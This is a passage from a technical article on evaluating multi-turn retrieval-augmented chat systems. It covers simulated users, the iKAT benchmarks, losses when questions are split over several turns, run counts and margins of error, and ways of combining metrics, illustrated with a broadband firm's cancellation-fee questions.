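The researchers tested this on a RAG system with 300 Wikipedia articles, 100 of which served as sources for the simulated user. Gemini 2.0 Flash was both the simulated user and the evaluator, and GPT-5 Nano was the validator. A full run had 100 conversations of five turns. On average, the validator rejected 128.4 of the 500 turns, about a quarter.

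The researchers read 109 rejected turns from one run and sorted them by fault.

| Fault | Turns |
|---|---|
| Reference answer wrong or incomplete | 49 |
| Standalone question still relied on the conversation | 27 |
| Question or answer mentioned the source document | 17 |
| Message didn't connect to the conversation | 9 |
| Standalone question changed the meaning | 4 |
| Wrong label | 2 |
| No real fault | 1 |

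In 80 of the 109 turns, the fault was in the reference answer or the standalone question. Without a validator, the evaluator would often have compared good answers with bad references. But the validator checked each turn only once, so a rewritten turn could contain a new mistake.

Two people then reviewed 200 turns. They judged more than 90 percent of the reference answers correct and more than 90 percent of the messages plausible, but the source document contained the answers to only 87.5 percent of the questions. In the other cases, the simulated user had usually asked about something in the system's answer that wasn't in the document. For example, after answer B it might ask how the firm will pay back the deposit. If its source page covers only cancelling, the reference answer will be that the document doesn't contain this information. A system that finds the right answer on another page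 could then be marked wrong.

### Repeat runs and deliberate damage

Because the simulated user reacts to the system, it asks different questions in each run. The researchers ran the test five times with the same documents and compared the questions by meaning. In the first turn, 39 percent of the questions were unique, and by the fifth turn 99 percent were. Two systems tested this way will therefore mostly answer different questions.

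The average scores still varied little over ten runs, and the largest gap between any metric's highest and lowest value was 0.07. The researchers used these ranges to check whether deliberately damaging the system changes the scores. The undamaged system gives its generator ten passages and the full conversation.

| Version of the system | Forgetfulness | Correctness | Faithfulness | Context precision |
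|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, range over ten runs | 0.06–0.12 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.72–0.78 |
| No conversation history | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Only the first message as history | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Only the last three utterances | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Three passages | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| One passage | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Removing the conversation history made the system forget, almost halved context precision and lowered correctness by about 11 points. Faithfulness stayed within its usual range, so a firm that monitored only faithfulness would not have detected these problems.

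The fourth row may be less reassuring than it looks. The researchers explain that their simulated user asks only simple follow-up questions, so it never needs anything from much earlier in the conversation. A customer who gives the date of the letter in the first message and asks in the sixth whether the deadline has passed would be a harder test. Forgetfulness also doesn't measure memory alone, since it rose when the system had its full history but only one passage. The researchers ran each damaged version only once, so the small changes could be due to chance.

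The scores also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 replaced Gemini as the simulated user, the same RAG system's faithfulness rose to 0.97 and its correctness to 0.99. The validator rejected only 54 turns. GPT-5 may write better turns, but the researchers suspect GPT-5 Nano is more lenient toward text from a related model. They suggest using unrelated models for the two roles. As in the shopping tests, a fair comparison of two systems needs the same simulated user for both.

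### Simulated conversations and fixed questions on one system

The researchers also tested a RAG system from an industrial partner. They replaced its documents with SQuAD, a public collection of Wikipedia passages with questions written by people. For each of 100 documents, the simulated user held a five-turn conversation, and the researchers took five of SQuAD's own questions. This gave 500 simulated questions and 500 human-written ones.

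| Metric | Simulated conversations | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Context precision | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Correctness | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The researchers blame the retriever, which searches with only the user's latest message. Most messages in the simulated conversations made little sense alone, so the retriever found worse passages. The drop in context recall and precision fits this explanation, but they didn't confirm it directly by repeating the test with rewritten messages.

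Faithfulness fell by a third although almost all the answers were still correct, probably because the generator took some facts from the earlier conversation and some from its training data, which is likely to include Wikipedia. Faithfulness scores also depend on which passages the answers are checked against. Katsis and colleagues scored answers that people had written or corrected, and the same answers scored 0.86 against the passages that annotators had selected but 0.67 against the passages that a retriever found. Some of the drop to 0.61 may therefore come from missing passages rather than from the generator starting to invent things.

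Poor retrieval is more likely to lower correctness at the broadband firm. A model may name a film's director correctly from its training data, but it can't reliably give the firm's current fees that way, so when the retriever misses P3, the answer will usually be wrong.

The comparison has other weaknesses:

- **One persona.** The simulated user always asked short, precise questions. *RAG-DIVE* allows other roles, such as a user who overlooks parts of the answer and repeats questions, but the researchers didn't test them.
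- **One model in two roles.** Gemini wrote the questions and reference answers and also judged the system's answers. If it misread a document, it could make the same mistake twice.
- **Different questions.** People wrote the SQuAD questions to be understood alone, while the validator rejects any later message that can be. After a question about the Eiffel Tower, it accepts "When was it built?" but not "When was the Eiffel Tower built?"

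The last point probably exaggerates the gap. In the conversations that Katsis and colleagues collected, annotators marked only 120 of 675 later questions (18 percent) as unable to stand alone. Real customers will sometimes write messages like "Am I too late?", but probably not every time.

The two tests agreed much better on the effects of changes to the system than on the scores themselves. Giving the generator one passage instead of five lowered faithfulness in both, from 0.61 to 0.44 in the conversations and from 0.93 to 0.85 on the fixed questions. Replacing the embedding model with another well-known one lowered context precision in both. Longer passages made no real difference in either test. The simulated conversations were therefore useful for comparing versions of one system, but their scores can't be compared with scores from the fixed questions.

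### Conversations that people wrote in advance

Katsis and colleagues instead tested on a fixed set of conversations collected in advance. Thirteen annotators chatted with a live RAG system. At each turn, they replaced irrelevant passages and corrected the answer where needed before asking the next question. Each conversation took 30 to 60 minutes, and the annotators corrected the answer in 92 percent of the turns. The benchmark has 110 conversations with 842 turns in total.

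To test a new system, the evaluator gives it the conversation up to a certain question, including the corrected answers, and scores only its answer to that question. Every system gets the same questions, so the evaluator can compare systems turn by turn. The reference answers and relevant passages for these questions already exist.

The corrected history also hides some failures. If a system would have given answer A at turn 1, that answer doesn't affect the later turns, because the history the system receives contains a good first answer instead. The customer also can't leave the conversation. Each of the 842 scores measures how well a system continues a conversation that has gone well so far.

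Fixed conversations make human checks easier. On 159 of the turns, three annotators per turn compared answers from two models with the reference answer. Katsis and colleagues then used a rank correlation to measure how well automatic metrics matched the annotators' preferences.

| Metric | Correlation with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| LLM judge with the reference answer | 0.33 |
| Word and embedding overlap with the reference answer and the passages | 0.24 |
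| Ragas faithfulness | 0.01 |
| Ragas answer relevance | −0.03 |

The faithfulness metric correlated well with the annotators' own faithfulness ratings, so it measured what it should. But it barely predicted which answer people preferred, and even the best metric in the table matched their preferences only loosely.

The researchers also had a language model write 200 conversations from the same documents. Each needed 4.6 different passages on average, compared with 16.9 for the human conversations. The questions were longer, averaging 13.7 words against 8.6, and the model rarely succeeded in writing one that couldn't be answered from the documents. Questions tended to repeat in longer conversations. Every model tested got a higher faithfulness score on these conversations than on the human ones.

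This is consistent with the industrial comparison, where faithfulness was lower in the simulated conversations than on standalone questions. Standalone questions are easier to retrieve documents for than any conversation. The order from easiest to hardest may be standalone questions, conversations written by a model, and conversations written by people, but no study has tested all three on the same system.

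### Ten customers and two averages

Scores for single turns don't show whether the customer got what they came for. Suppose the firm runs the two-turn conversation ten times. Answer A sounds complete, so some simulated customers leave, believing they know the cost. The others mention the price rise and get answer B.

As in the earlier example, faithfulness is 1.0 for answer A and 0.67 for answer B. A conversation that ends after turn 1 therefore averages 1.0, and one with both turns averages (1.0 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. The shorter conversation fails because the customer leaves expecting to pay for the remaining months, although cancelling is free. The longer one succeeds because the customer learns the right rule from answer B.

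If $q$ is the share of customers who leave after turn 1, then

$$\text{Mean faithfulness} = q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot\frac{5}{6} = \frac{5}{6} + \frac{q}{6} \qquad \text{Task success} = 1 - q$$

| Customers who leave after turn 1 | Mean faithfulness per conversation | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

When three more customers leave early, faithfulness rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and task success falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The system's answers are the same in both cases, but fewer conversations include answer B, which is the only useful answer and the only one with an unsupported claim.

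Other ways of averaging don't help. Faithfulness rises from 0.88 to 0.92 if the firm averages over all turns instead of conversations, and from 0.84 to 0.90 if it pools all the claims. Correctness could also mislead, because if the reference answer for turn 1 were based only on P2, answer A would get full marks and the customers who left would look well served.

Faithfulness and task success don't always move in opposite directions. If answer B didn't mention the deposit, faithfulness would be 1.0 in every row, while task success would still fall from 1.0 to 0. If the invented claim were in the first answer instead of the second, both scores would fall as more customers left. Faithfulness per conversation depends on which turns take place, while task success depends on what the customer believes at the end.

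Reporting faithfulness separately for each turn removes the distortion, because it would be 1.0 at turn 1 and 0.67 at turn 2 whether four or seven customers left. The firm should also report how many conversations reached each turn, which would be ten and then six if four customers left, or ten and then three if seven left. It should always report task success as a share of all the conversations that began.

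A judge that reads the whole conversation could also detect that a customer left with the wrong idea, but only if it is given the customer's circumstances. In the conversations that end after turn 1, the price rise never comes up, so the text looks like a question with a good answer. Comparing the conversation with the firm's separate record of the right outcome reveals the failure.

Some methods combine the two levels. Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, argues that most automatic methods score one turn after a fixed history and so miss the different paths a conversation can take. Joko's method, FACE, splits the system's responses into small pieces, uses a language model to score each piece for qualities such as relevance, and combines these scores into one per quality for the whole conversation. Joko reports that the scores agree closely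 with human ratings. But averaging over pieces could have the same weakness as averaging over turns, since a short conversation contributes only the pieces it contains.

### Shared tasks with simulated users

The largest public tests of whole conversations come from iKAT, the TREC track on personal search assistants. In 2025 it added an interactive task in which participants' systems talked to a simulated user in real time. *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025), a paper by one participating team, mentions response time, which tests with stored conversations don't measure, as one of the new difficulties.

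If every simulated user could go in any direction, the conversations would be hard to compare. Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues (2026), in *TREC iKAT 2025*, describe how the organisers kept them on similar paths:

1. The organisers wrote conversations on topics such as making good coffee, and took five short questions from each in a fixed order. One of the coffee questions is how roasting affects the taste.
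2. The simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, has a list of personal facts and turns the current question into a message.
3. A language model grades the system's response from 0 to 5 on how well it answers the question.
4. If the grade is above 3, the simulated user moves on. Otherwise, it gives feedback and asks again, up to three times, before moving on anyway.
5. After the last question, it says goodbye.

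The simulated user therefore never leaves early, which avoids the problem with the ten broadband customers, but it also means the task can't show which systems make people leave.

NIST's assessors then rated the responses to each of the five questions for engagement, relevance and overall quality. For the whole conversation, they rated personalisation, flow of information, trustworthiness, user satisfaction and how well the system took the initiative, for example by asking clarifying questions. The final score is the harmonic mean of overall quality and satisfaction, each weighted by how confident the assessor was, so a low value for either keeps the score low.

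Of the 23 systems, the one with the highest overall score, 0.79, was a baseline that passed the conversation to GPT-4.1 mini without retrieval, but it scored only 0.47 for trustworthiness. The second-best system, which did retrieve passages, scored 0.77 overall and 0.72 for trustworthiness. Three other models ran both with and without retrieval, which gives a closer comparison.

| Model | Final score with / without retrieval | Trustworthiness with / without retrieval |
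|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.49 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.44 |
| Llama 8B | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.47 |

Retrieval raised trustworthiness by 16 to 22 points each time, but it clearly raised the final score only for the smallest model. Aliannejadi and colleagues conclude that the assessors noticed invented facts in the answers written without retrieval. Those answers may also have seemed less reliable because they cited no sources. In either case, a final score that leaves out trustworthiness can rank a system that answers entirely from memory first, which might be acceptable for questions about coffee but not for questions about a broadband firm's fees.

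Citation quality was also a poor guide to the final score. The system with the best nDCG@3 for its cited passages, 0.277, came 13th overall, while the system that came second overall had an nDCG@3 of 0.157. These nDCG@3 figures are rough because the organisers reused relevance judgments from a different task and treated unjudged passages as irrelevant.

The organisers ran two of their own systems in both the interactive task and an older task with fixed conversations. The systems differed only in whether they used the personal facts. Aliannejadi and colleagues report that the personalised version did better in both tasks and that the gap was larger with the simulated user, at 0.61 against 0.42. But in the fixed conversations, the personalised version was slightly ahead on nDCG@5, at 0.390 against 0.380, and behind on nugget recall, at 0.092 against 0.110. One pair of systems is too little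 evidence to conclude that simulated users separate systems better than fixed conversations do.

The human ratings apply only to the systems, and nobody compared the simulated user with real people in this task. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) lists faults that the organisers noticed. Near the end of a conversation, the simulated user sometimes acted like the assistant, offering to answer further questions or thanking the system for its curiosity. The nine personas had different interests but wrote in the same style. Models with up to seven billion parameters strayed from the topic too often to be usable.

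The simulated user's mistakes can also affect the system's score. In a debating task described in the same article, the simulated user sometimes switched sides halfway through, and assessors had to decide whether the system's reply still made sense. Gohsen and colleagues recommend repeating each conversation several times, ideally with different simulators.

### Varied behaviour in 2026

In 2026, iKAT moved from TREC to a workshop at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. Each system again talked to a simulated user until that user ended the conversation. For every turn, the system had to submit its response, its ranked passages and the personal facts it had used.

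The new edition also varied how the simulated users behaved. Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up from a participant's point of view in *RALI@iKAT 2026*. The organisers reused 15 conversations from earlier years and created four types of user, u1 to u4. The types want the same information and have the same personal facts but behave differently, for example in patience or command of the language. The organisers didn't tell participants what each type was like. There were 44 combinations of conversation and user type.

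The differences between the user types are hard to interpret. In the best of Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović's five submissions, nDCG@5 was 0.709 with u4 and between 0.468 and 0.482 with the others. That could be because u4 writes clearer messages or because it had easier topics, since it took part in all 15 conversations and the other types in only nine or ten. Only six conversations had all four types, which Hui and colleagues consider too few for a proper comparison. A firm that wants to know whether impatient customers get worse answers should run every goal with every persona.

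All the published results come from a language model's judgments of the cited passages, each response and the whole conversation. The table shows three teams, including Bernard, Keller and Schaer (*CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026*, 2026).

| Team and version | nDCG@5 | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues, one retriever | 0.557 | 3.93 |
| Hui and colleagues, combined with word search and re-ranking | 0.580 | 3.93 |
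| Zerhoudi and colleagues, one rewriter | 0.469 | 3.77 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, three kinds of query combined | 0.534 | 3.61 |
| Bernard and colleagues, first version | below 0.04 | 3.16 |
| Bernard and colleagues, second version | below 0.02 | 2.84 |

In each of the first two teams' studies, better retrieval did not increase satisfaction. Hui and colleagues used the same generator and the top five passages in all four versions. The version with the worst retrieval had the highest average ratings for both single responses and whole conversations, and they have no explanation for this. Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović's versions differed in more than retrieval because the later ones included unrelated fixes. With 44 conversations per version and no significance tests, a gap of 0.16 points in satisfaction may be due to chance.

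The topics may explain part of it. Current models know a lot about coffee, travel and exercise, so they can write a good response from mediocre passages, and the winning baseline in 2025 did so without any passages. Mediocre passages would probably do more harm to the broadband firm's responses, because its rules are only on its own pages.

The last two rows show two versions of a system by Bernard and colleagues, who let a language model decide when to search. It often didn't search, so the first version supplied passages for 41.5 percent of the user's messages and the second for only 14.5 percent. Both scored clearly lower on satisfaction than the other teams' systems. But the judge rated them almost the same for trustworthiness, at 3.02 and 3.00, although the first cited passages nearly three times as often. In 2025, human assessors had rated systems without retrieval far lower for trustworthiness.

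The systems and conversations differed between the two years, so this isn't a direct comparison between people and the model. None of the three teams had human ratings of its 2026 conversations to compare with the judge's. Hui and colleagues say a manual evaluation was still in progress when they wrote.

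## Finding the cause when scores fall over several turns

If the broadband system answers first messages well and later ones badly, the retriever may be missing passages, the generator may be misusing the passages it has, or the later questions may be harder. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, Claude Haiku's average score fell from 72.3 on first questions to 47.3 two turns later, and any of these three causes could explain the drop.

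Handa and Azad asked the same questions whole and split into clues, so harder questions can't explain the drop in scores they found. They used a third form of each question to trace the drop further.

### One question in three forms

Take the broadband customer whose letter came five weeks ago, for whom the right answer is 105 euros.

| Form | What the system receives |
|---|---|
| Whole | "My price went up, the letter came five weeks ago and I have seven months left. What does it cost to cancel?" |
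| Listed | One message with four clues: I want to know what cancelling costs; my price went up; the letter came five weeks ago; I have seven months left |
| Split | The same four clues in four messages, with a reply from the system after each |

The listed form contains the same facts as the whole question and arrives in one message, so any drop between them comes from rewording. The further drop to the split form comes from spreading the clues over several turns. If $W$, $L$ and $S$ are the average scores on the whole, listed and split forms, then

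$$W - S = \underbrace{(W - L)}_{\text{rewording loss}} + \underbrace{(L - S)}_{\text{spreading loss}}$$

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested fifteen models on 600 tasks, such as maths problems and database queries, with each task given whole, as a list, or spread over several turns. Scores fell by an average of 39 percent when the tasks were spread over turns. With the listed form, the models kept 95.1 percent of their score on the whole form, so nearly all of the loss came from the spreading. The tests had no retriever, which may react to wording quite differently from a language model.

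Handa and Azad therefore added a search before every reply. Their test used 750 questions, ten language models, seven retrievers and a baseline without retrieval, with five runs per question, and included 1.5 million simulated conversations. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and reworded each clue to fit the conversation.

A conversation ended when the system gave exactly the right answer or the clues ran out. Its score was the highest token F1 among the system's answers.

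### Rewording or spreading

When the retriever searched with all the user's messages so far, the average score fell by 5.1 F1 points (11.7 percent), from 43.6 on whole questions to 38.5 on split ones. The table shows five of the seven retrievers and the baseline. A negative spreading loss means the system did better on the split form than on the listed one.

| Retriever | Whole | Rewording loss | Spreading loss | Split | Total loss |
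|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| Embedding search | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 39.4 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 43.8 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 40.8 | 4.8 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 40.7 | 3.7 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 4.0 |

BM25 and HippoRAG had similar net losses, 6.5 and 4.8 points, but the causes differed, which the totals alone don't show. Rewording lowered BM25's score from 36.5 to 24.8, and it then regained 5.2 points over the turns to finish at 30.0. HippoRAG lost only 1.4 points to rewording but another 3.4 to spreading.

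BM25 matches words, and the clues are full of phrases like "I'm trying to find out" and "that person", which probably pull in irrelevant passages. Its recall@5 fell from 45.6 percent on whole questions to 18.6 percent on listed ones. HippoRAG first uses a language model to pick out the names in the query, then looks them up in a graph of linked entities, so the filler makes little difference. Its recall rose slightly, from 61.7 to 65.1 percent. ToG-2 and LightRAG also extract names or keywords first, and rewording hurt them little.

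The split form gives BM25 several searches, and a later one can find a passage that the single search missed. But some of the 5.2 points may come from the scoring, because a system that receives the question in four messages can attempt four answers and keep the best score, while the other two forms allow only one attempt. The table therefore probably understates the harm of spreading the question over several messages for every retriever.

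The losses also appear when the scoring accepts different wording. On three of the models, the average loss was 3.8 points with an LLM judge that did so, compared with 4.1 points with token F1, which scores by shared words.

### Found passages that the generator can't see

The retriever found 61.0 percent of the needed passages over a whole conversation when it searched with only the latest message, compared with 56.7 percent when it searched with the whole question. Yet the answers were 7.1 points worse when it used only the latest message.

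The likely reason is that the generator never received all those passages together. In Handa and Azad's set-up, it bases each reply on the conversation so far and only the passages from the current search. The last search found just 43.2 percent of the needed passages. When the query included all the messages, the searches found 55.8 percent of the needed passages over the conversation, and the last search found 51.3 percent.

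One of their logged conversations shows how this works. The task is to find the start date of the *Real Housewives* series set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. At the second message, the retriever found the page on the Atlanta series, and the model mentioned that series' start date, 7 October 2008, but gave the New York date as its answer. At the fourth message, the retriever found WEKL's page, but the Atlanta page was no longer in the context. The model worked out that the state was Georgia and gave the right date, presumably because it had mentioned that date two messages earlier. If its earlier reply had mentioned only New York, it would have had to answer from memory.

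Missing passages may not fully explain the drop. Handa and Azad compared 54,876 pairs of runs in which both the whole question and the split conversation had retrieved every needed passage. The split conversations still scored 62.1, compared with 73.7 for the whole questions. They conclude that models struggle to combine evidence that arrives over several turns. However, they seem to have counted passages retrieved at any turn of a split conversation, so some could have dropped out of the context before the final answer. A test that kept every retrieved passage in the prompt would separate the two explanations.

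The system's own earlier replies can also lower its scores. Laban and colleagues found that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those answers when new facts arrive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on the same kinds of task with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply in finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, with a 22-point gain on tasks that call software functions and a 13-point drop on coding. Among conversations with a simple right or wrong outcome, the change fixed 51 percent of the failures and turned 15 percent of the successes into failures.

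Deleting old replies is riskier in a RAG system, because a reply may be the only remaining record of a passage, as with the Atlanta date. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports an extreme case in which agents diagnosing phone problems lost all their earlier messages, including the results of their checks, and their success rate fell to zero.

### The gap between good and bad runs

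The same question can get a good answer in one run and a bad one in the next. Handa and Azad measured this spread for each question as

$$U = \text{90th percentile of its scores} - \text{10th percentile of its scores}$$

With only five runs, the percentiles are interpolated between neighbouring scores. If a system answers a question correctly four times out of five, the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th is 40, so $U$ is 60.

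On average, $U$, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores, rose from 13.4 points on whole questions to 19.7 on split ones. The 90th percentile fell by only 1.9 points and the 10th by 8.2, so the decline was mostly in the bad runs. Without retrieval, both percentiles fell by about four points and the gap didn't change. Perhaps a RAG conversation can't recover from an unlucky early search or wording.

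The average can hide this. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its spread almost doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best runs improved while its worst runs got worse.

Setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time, doesn't eliminate the variation in scores. Laban and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o's spread on whole tasks from 17.8 to 2.8 points. On split tasks, setting the simulated user's temperature to 0 as well still left a spread of 29.7 points, down from 41.0. Small differences remain at temperature 0, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

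### Which fixes helped which retrievers

Handa and Azad tried two ways of repeating the user's clues on three of the models. One adds a final message that restates all the clues, and the other repeats all earlier clues in every new message. The table shows how much of the loss each method recovered when the retriever searched with only the latest message.

| Fix | HippoRAG, LightRAG, ToG-2 | BM25, embedding search, RAPTOR, HippoRAG2 |
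|---|---|---|
| Restate everything at the end | 92–123% | 7–39% |
| Repeat earlier clues every time | 94–117% | 38–49%, but BM25 got worse |

Repetition helps when the restated text is a good search query. That is the case for the retrievers that extract names or keywords first, but BM25 and embedding search still depend on how the clues are worded. The final restatement is also unrealistic, because a live system can't predict which message will be the last.

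Searching with all the messages instead of just the latest one reduced the loss for every retriever except BM25, which lost 6.5 points with all the messages and 3.6 with the latest. Plan-on-Graph, an agentic method, lost only 2.0 points with all the messages. But it scored only 33.4 on whole questions, about the same as BM25 with the same models, and each search took 22 calls to a language model.

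### Running the test on one's own system

The broadband firm can run the comparison in six steps. Microsoft's public *Lost in Conversation* code covers the version without retrieval, so the firm would have to add its own search step.

1. **Write the questions.** Each should combine several facts, have a short reference answer and come with its relevant passages marked.
2. **Split them into clues and check every set by hand.** The clues must keep all names and numbers and must not give away an intermediate step, such as the fact that the 30 days are over. Preparing 100 tasks took Laban and colleagues about three hours of manual work.
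3. **Check that the clues are complete.** Give the generator the marked passages directly and ask both the whole and the listed form. If the listed form does worse, some clues may have lost information. Handa and Azad made a similar check without any passages, but a model can't know the firm's fees from memory.
4. **Run all three forms five times per question.** Keep every setting the same and log the passages from every search. Score the last answer as well as the best one, since a customer can't tell which attempt was best.
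5. **Read the simulated user's messages.** The user model rewords the clues again as it talks, which the listed form doesn't control for. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* used GPT-5 to look for messages that no longer contained enough information, and removed 3 of 23 maths problems and 6 of 25 coding tasks. Those were tasks that models had often failed, so the rate over all tasks is probably lower. Laban and colleagues found errors by their simulator's components in under 5 percent of the conversations they inspected.
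6. **Compare the losses with the recall of the last search,** change one part of the system and run the test again.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Listed far below whole, with lower recall | The retriever depends on the question's wording | Rewrite the query or extract its key terms |
| Split below listed, with low recall in the last search | Needed passages are missing from the final context | Search with all the messages, or keep earlier passages |
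| Split below listed, with high recall in the last search | The generator misuses the passages or sticks to an earlier answer | Restate the customer's facts before answering |
| Similar averages but a larger spread | Some conversations go wrong early | Read the worst runs turn by turn |

The cases in the second and third rows can occur together, so the firm should replay some failed conversations with the marked passages added to the last prompt. If the answers become correct, retrieval caused the failures.

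### How many questions and how many runs

One run per question isn't enough to measure small differences reliably. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores of AI agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found more variation on tasks with several turns than on its general tasks.

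The number of tasks also affects how much scores vary between repeat runs. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which has more than 500 tasks of each kind, repeat runs of the same model differed by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* used only 18 to 25 tasks of each kind, and its repeat runs had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, even though the user's messages were identical each time.

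A small pilot lets the firm calculate what it needs. If it asks $n$ questions and runs each form $m$ times, the 95 percent margin of error on the total loss is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + (s_W^2 + s_S^2)/m}{n}}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true loss from question to question, and $s_W$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations between runs of the same question in the whole and split forms. Suppose the pilot gives 25, 20 and 30 points.

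| Questions | Runs per form | Runs in total, per form | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±8.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±5.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±5.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±4.1 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.8 |

With these numbers, 100 questions with five runs each are too few to reliably detect a loss of 5.1 points, but 200 are enough. Going from five runs to ten barely helps, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Adding questions is therefore a better use of computing time than repeating runs, though someone has to write and check them. Five runs are a reasonable compromise. Ten, the number Laban and colleagues used, give a better estimate of how much the scores for a single question vary.

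### What the comparison leaves out

The simulated user in this design always cooperates and never leaves, and the conversation ends as soon as the system answers correctly. Laban and colleagues expect losses with real users to be larger for such reasons. A customer who leaves after the first wrong answer would count as a failure in the firm's task success figures but could count as a success in the simulation, because the simulated user stays until the last clue.

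The simulated user can be less cooperative without making the comparison between systems unfair. Chen and colleagues tested withdrawn suggestions by inserting them at set points in fixed wording, so every system faced the same ones. The firm could do the same with a message that wrongly disputes a correct answer.

Every question in the design also has an answer in the documents, usually a name, a date or a number. Longer answers, such as a full explanation of the cancellation rules, need to be scored by claims or nuggets instead of token F1. The firm would need separate tests for questions that are unanswerable or too vague to answer, both of which appear in Rosenthal and colleagues' benchmark.

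The method also suits only questions whose parts depend on each other. When Laban and colleagues split a translation task into batches of sentences, two models did about as well as they did with the whole document, because they could translate each batch separately. If a customer asks about the cancellation fee and then about the shop's opening hours, the questions are separate, and joining them would reveal little about how the system handles a conversation.

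## Combining the scores to choose between systems

The broadband firm now has several scores for each system and has to choose a system. The example here is the customer whose letter came ten days ago, who can cancel free of charge and mentions the price rise in the first message. The answer relevance figures below are assumptions, because that score depends on the embedding model.

| | System A | System B |
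|---|---|---|
| Context precision, judged against the question | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Context recall | 0 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Answer relevance (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Task success | No | Yes |

### Averaging the metrics

A plain average of the four metrics is 0.87 for System B and 0.68 for System A, which correctly ranks System B first. However, a firm that wants to avoid writing reference answers will leave out context recall, and the other three metrics average 0.91 for System A and 0.82 for System B. The firm would then choose System A, which charges customers a fee they don't owe.

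*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) ranked five retrieval methods by such an average. Each method passed ten passages to the same generator, GPT-4o mini, for the same 250 biomedical questions. The table shows the two best methods and a run without retrieval.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
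| Embedding search with re-ranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 | 0.827 |
| Embedding search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| No retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.287 | 0.316 |

Re-ranking won by 0.005 because it gained slightly more in precision than it lost in recall. If recall counted twice, plain embedding search would win by 0.835 to 0.832. Bal and Puhan give confidence intervals of up to about ±0.04 for the separate metrics and none for the average, so the order of the top two means little. They base their advice to practitioners on the separate metrics, recommending re-ranking where irrelevant passages do the most harm and plain embedding search where missed passages do.

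The run without retrieval had the highest faithfulness score because the tool looks for claims that contradict the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context. None of the four metrics measures whether the answer is correct.

An average is most useful for noticing a large change. For example, a method that searched with several rewordings of each question had 0.138 lower precision than plain embedding search, and its average fell to 0.772.

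A harmonic mean, like the one in iKAT's final score, penalises very low values more heavily. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a contest between RAG systems. The organisers calculated correctness as the harmonic mean of how much of the reference answer a system covered and how much of its own answer related to the question. They ranked the systems by correctness and faithfulness together. System A covers nothing in the reference answer, so its correctness would be 0 however relevant its answer was.

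### Minimum levels

The firm could instead require a minimum on each metric, such as 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.8 for context recall. System A would fail on recall, so the firm would know to work on its retriever. This method suits faults that are too serious for high scores on other metrics to make up for.

But System B would fail too, because of the deposit promise, and the firm would not learn which system does less harm. Having several minimums also makes it more likely that a good system fails by chance. If a good system has an independent 5 percent chance of falling below each of five minimums, it has a 23 percent chance of failing at least one.

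### The AGO quality gate

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a more developed system of minimums, which an IT consulting firm uses to assess its clients' RAG systems. AGO makes one of four decisions about each test question.

| Decision | Reason |
|---|---|
| Block | A check fails that the client marked as blocking, or one on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data or a missing expected source |
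| Manual review | Another check fails, or the LLM judge returns an invalid score |
| Not evaluable | No check produced a result |
| Promote | None of the above |

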